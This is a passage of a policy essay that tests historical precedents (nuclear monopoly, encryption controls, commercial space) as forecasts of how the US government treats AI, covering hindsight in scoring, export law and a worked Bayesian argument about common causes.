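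The last difference is in strategic value. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites to keep Iran from getting one. An AI model a year behind the best is merely less useful. AI Frontiers concludes that AI's value rises gradually with performance, as with most technologies.

The essay's one exception is superintelligence, which it allows might give its first owner a lasting advantage, if it ever arrives. Aschenbrenner expects that it will, and this is the main reason he predicts a government project. Much of the dispute over the analogy is therefore about whether superintelligence is coming and what it would do. People who expect it soon can accept nearly everything in the essay about present-day AI and still think the nuclear precedent will eventually prove right.

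Even then, officials might not notice the moment. In 1949, American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some senior officials still didn't want to believe it. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, probably nothing comparable would reveal a rival's first superintelligent system, and people may take some time to agree that one exists. This weakens any forecast in which Washington acts suddenly after an unmistakable sign.

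The best defence of the analogy comes from Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She accepts that the technologies differ a lot. Her main finding is that many authors use the comparison in ways that don't require a close likeness:

- They borrow concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure that AI depends on.
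- They learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should control dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected this Baruch Plan. Some scholars conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that seems to lock in an American lead.
- They take ambitious ideas more seriously, since governments once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international organization.

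Hendrycks borrows nuclear ideas without expecting or wanting a nuclear-style monopoly on AI. He and his co-authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argue against a Manhattan Project-style government push for AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Hatz is right that an inexact analogy can still be a useful aid to thinking. A historian can learn something about AI from the Baruch Plan without thinking that model weights are like plutonium. But a forecaster who predicts state ownership because AI is like the bomb has to show that AI shares whatever features of the bomb led to state ownership.

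The nuclear analogy could help a forecast even if it is inaccurate, because officials who believe that AI is like the bomb may treat it that way. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The leading models stayed in private hands, but the recommendation shows that the idea had supporters well outside the AI laboratories.

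### If the nuclear case starts in 1954

The nuclear monopoly's score of zero depends on treating the 1946 Act as the precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build, own and operate reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The government owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, much as the FAA now must with rockets.

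The 1954 Act also let the United States share civilian nuclear technology with countries that signed a cooperation agreement. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States now pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which get fuel for ordinary reactors and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. Nuclear data remained secret by default, although the Commission released much of what the power companies needed.

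If forecasters use the 1954 Act instead, the nuclear precedent gets two of the seven rows right, close to the three that commercial space gets. It predicts that private firms will own the main facilities and that foreign buyers will get the technology under licence, as they did with chips. It still fails on secrecy, publication and permission before release, and on the export rules for weights and for Anthropic's models. It makes no clear prediction about the state as buyer, because the government took the military output while electricity companies bought the reactors.

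The record counts strongly against the 1946 monopoly as a precedent but much less against nuclear precedents in general, which seriously weakens any claim that the nuclear precedent has failed. Hatz finds that early studies mostly drew on the 1940s, while more recent ones often use later arms control and regulation. She suggests that AI's rapid development explains the change. Researchers can reasonably change the period they compare with AI, but if forecasters do so whenever the facts change, their forecasts can never be proved wrong.

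Commercial space has the same problem. For most people, American spaceflight in the 1960s meant the Apollo programme, which NASA ran and paid for. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) recommends Apollo as the model for a national AI effort because it was public and civilian, unlike the secret, military Manhattan Project. Each project cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today. If "space" meant Apollo, the precedent would predict a large state programme and would no longer match the record on ownership.

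### Predictions written afterwards

One way to see how much hindsight could matter is to reword a prediction and score it again.

In the original table, the encryption prediction is that controls fall once comparable foreign products appear. If the prediction were only that the government starts with strict controls and later relaxes them, the withdrawn rule on model weights and the cancelled order against Anthropic would both count as hits, and encryption would score seven out of eight. The space prediction is just as flexible. If any tightening or loosening counted in its favour, even a flat ban or the end of licensing, space would gain the same two rows and score five out of seven. Encryption stays ahead in both versions, which is mildly reassuring, but the scores are a weak measure because rewording one sentence can raise them by two.

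Another check is to compare the precedents with a forecast that uses no history. Suppose someone had predicted in 2020 that Washington would treat AI like accounting software. Private firms would own it, the law would not make it secret, anyone could publish it, nobody would need permission to sell it, and the government would be one customer among many. All of that was right, at least as a matter of law, so this forecast scores at least five hits, as many as encryption does.

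This result is the most damaging for the encryption precedent. That precedent adds two predictions to the accounting-software forecast: that the government would try to stop publication and fail, and that export controls would fall as foreign rivals caught up. Neither happened with AI. Encryption's good score therefore shows mainly that the government treated AI at home as an ordinary commercial product, and is weak evidence that the struggle over encryption is repeating itself.

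### One export law

The three rows on export rules may also reflect American law more than anything about AI. BIS issued the chip controls, the rule on weights and the order against Anthropic under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. An office whose main power is to require export licences will tend to respond to any worry by requiring one, whether the technology resembles satellites or encryption or has no precedent.

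The order against Anthropic is a good example, because the law fitted it so badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from June 2026, looks at what else the government might have used:

- The sanctions law covers more kinds of transaction, and officials have already used it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers.
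- An executive order on foreign information technology lets officials act against products from hostile countries, so it is about imports rather than exports.
- An entry for the models on the Commerce Control List would have avoided the question of whether foreign employees and customers had received an export, but the administration had already announced that it was rescinding the entry for model weights.

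Officials may have chosen export law because it let them act in one afternoon, without ever deciding that a model was like a munition.

The November rule on rented chips fits the same pattern, in which each new control started from the one before it. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with its existing controls on shipments.

Civilian encryption and most commercial satellites now come under the same regulations as AI. The rules for AI were therefore likely to share some features with theirs, such as licence exceptions and friendlier terms for allies, even if no official ever thought about either history.

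This objection doesn't apply to the rest of the table, because permission before release and government purchases depend on other laws. The encryption precedent predicted both correctly, but so did the accounting-software forecast.

### Too early to judge

Six years is a short time compared with the precedents. The dispute over encryption lasted 24 years, from the invention of public-key cryptography in 1976 to the rule of January 2000. In 1982, six years in, academic cryptographers were agreeing to voluntary review of their work, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that they and the government had settled their differences. The Clipper chip, PGP and the court rulings on source code all came later.

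An early judgment about satellites would have been wrong in the opposite direction. By the summer of 1998, the Commerce Department had been in charge of all commercial communications satellites for almost two years. The change looked permanent, but Congress reversed it that October.

The Collingridge dilemma, which Vermeer cites in writing about the internet, is a general reason to expect governments to act late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't see what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is hard to change. A government that has mostly left AI companies alone for six years may be waiting for clearer evidence.

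The nuclear precedent has fit the record poorly so far, but its poor fit is the easiest of the three to explain. Congress created the monopoly a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities, and Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. If the prediction is that the state takes control after a catastrophe, a period without one hasn't tested it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a smaller shock, and two months later the main response from the White House was a voluntary accord. That is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the break-in was far less serious than Hiroshima. Aschenbrenner's forecast is also still open, because the period he named runs to the end of 2028.

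### What five matching results are worth

Five outcomes that all favour the same precedent can be strong evidence for it, but how strong depends to a surprising degree on whether they happened independently.

Take two precedents, A and B, with invented probabilities. If A is the right guide, each outcome had a 70 percent chance of happening. If B is the right guide, each had a 20 percent chance. One such outcome favours A by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. If five outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply:

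*3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 525*

A person who began with no preference would now think A the better guide with 99.8 percent confidence.

Now suppose one thing, such as a president who dislikes regulation, decided all five outcomes. Once the first has happened, the other four are certain, so they add no information. The odds stay at 3.5 to 1, and the same person should be only 78 percent confident.

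In practice, nobody knows whether there was a common cause. The table shows the results if there is some chance of one and the outcomes are otherwise independent.

| Chance that a single cause decided all five outcomes | Odds in favour of A | Confidence in A, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 525 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 75 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 50% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
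| 100% | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |

A 1 percent chance of a common cause removes most of the apparent evidence. Under B, the chance of five independent coincidences is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A common cause requires only one coincidence, which has a 1 in 5 chance. Multiplying that by the 1 percent chance that such a cause exists gives 1 in 500, so B is much more likely to produce the same results through a common cause than through five independent coincidences.

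For AI, the chance of a common cause is far higher than 1 percent. The same bureau issued all three export measures under the same law, and one administration made most of the decisions in the other cases. One might generously count two independent causes, the export law and a general American reluctance to regulate new products at home. With the invented figures, two independent outcomes give 3.5 × 3.5, or about 12 to 1.

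Odds of that size would be a fair reason to prefer encryption to the nuclear monopoly of 1946. They would not apply to the choice between encryption and commercial space, because the outcomes in that comparison don't all favor the same precedent.
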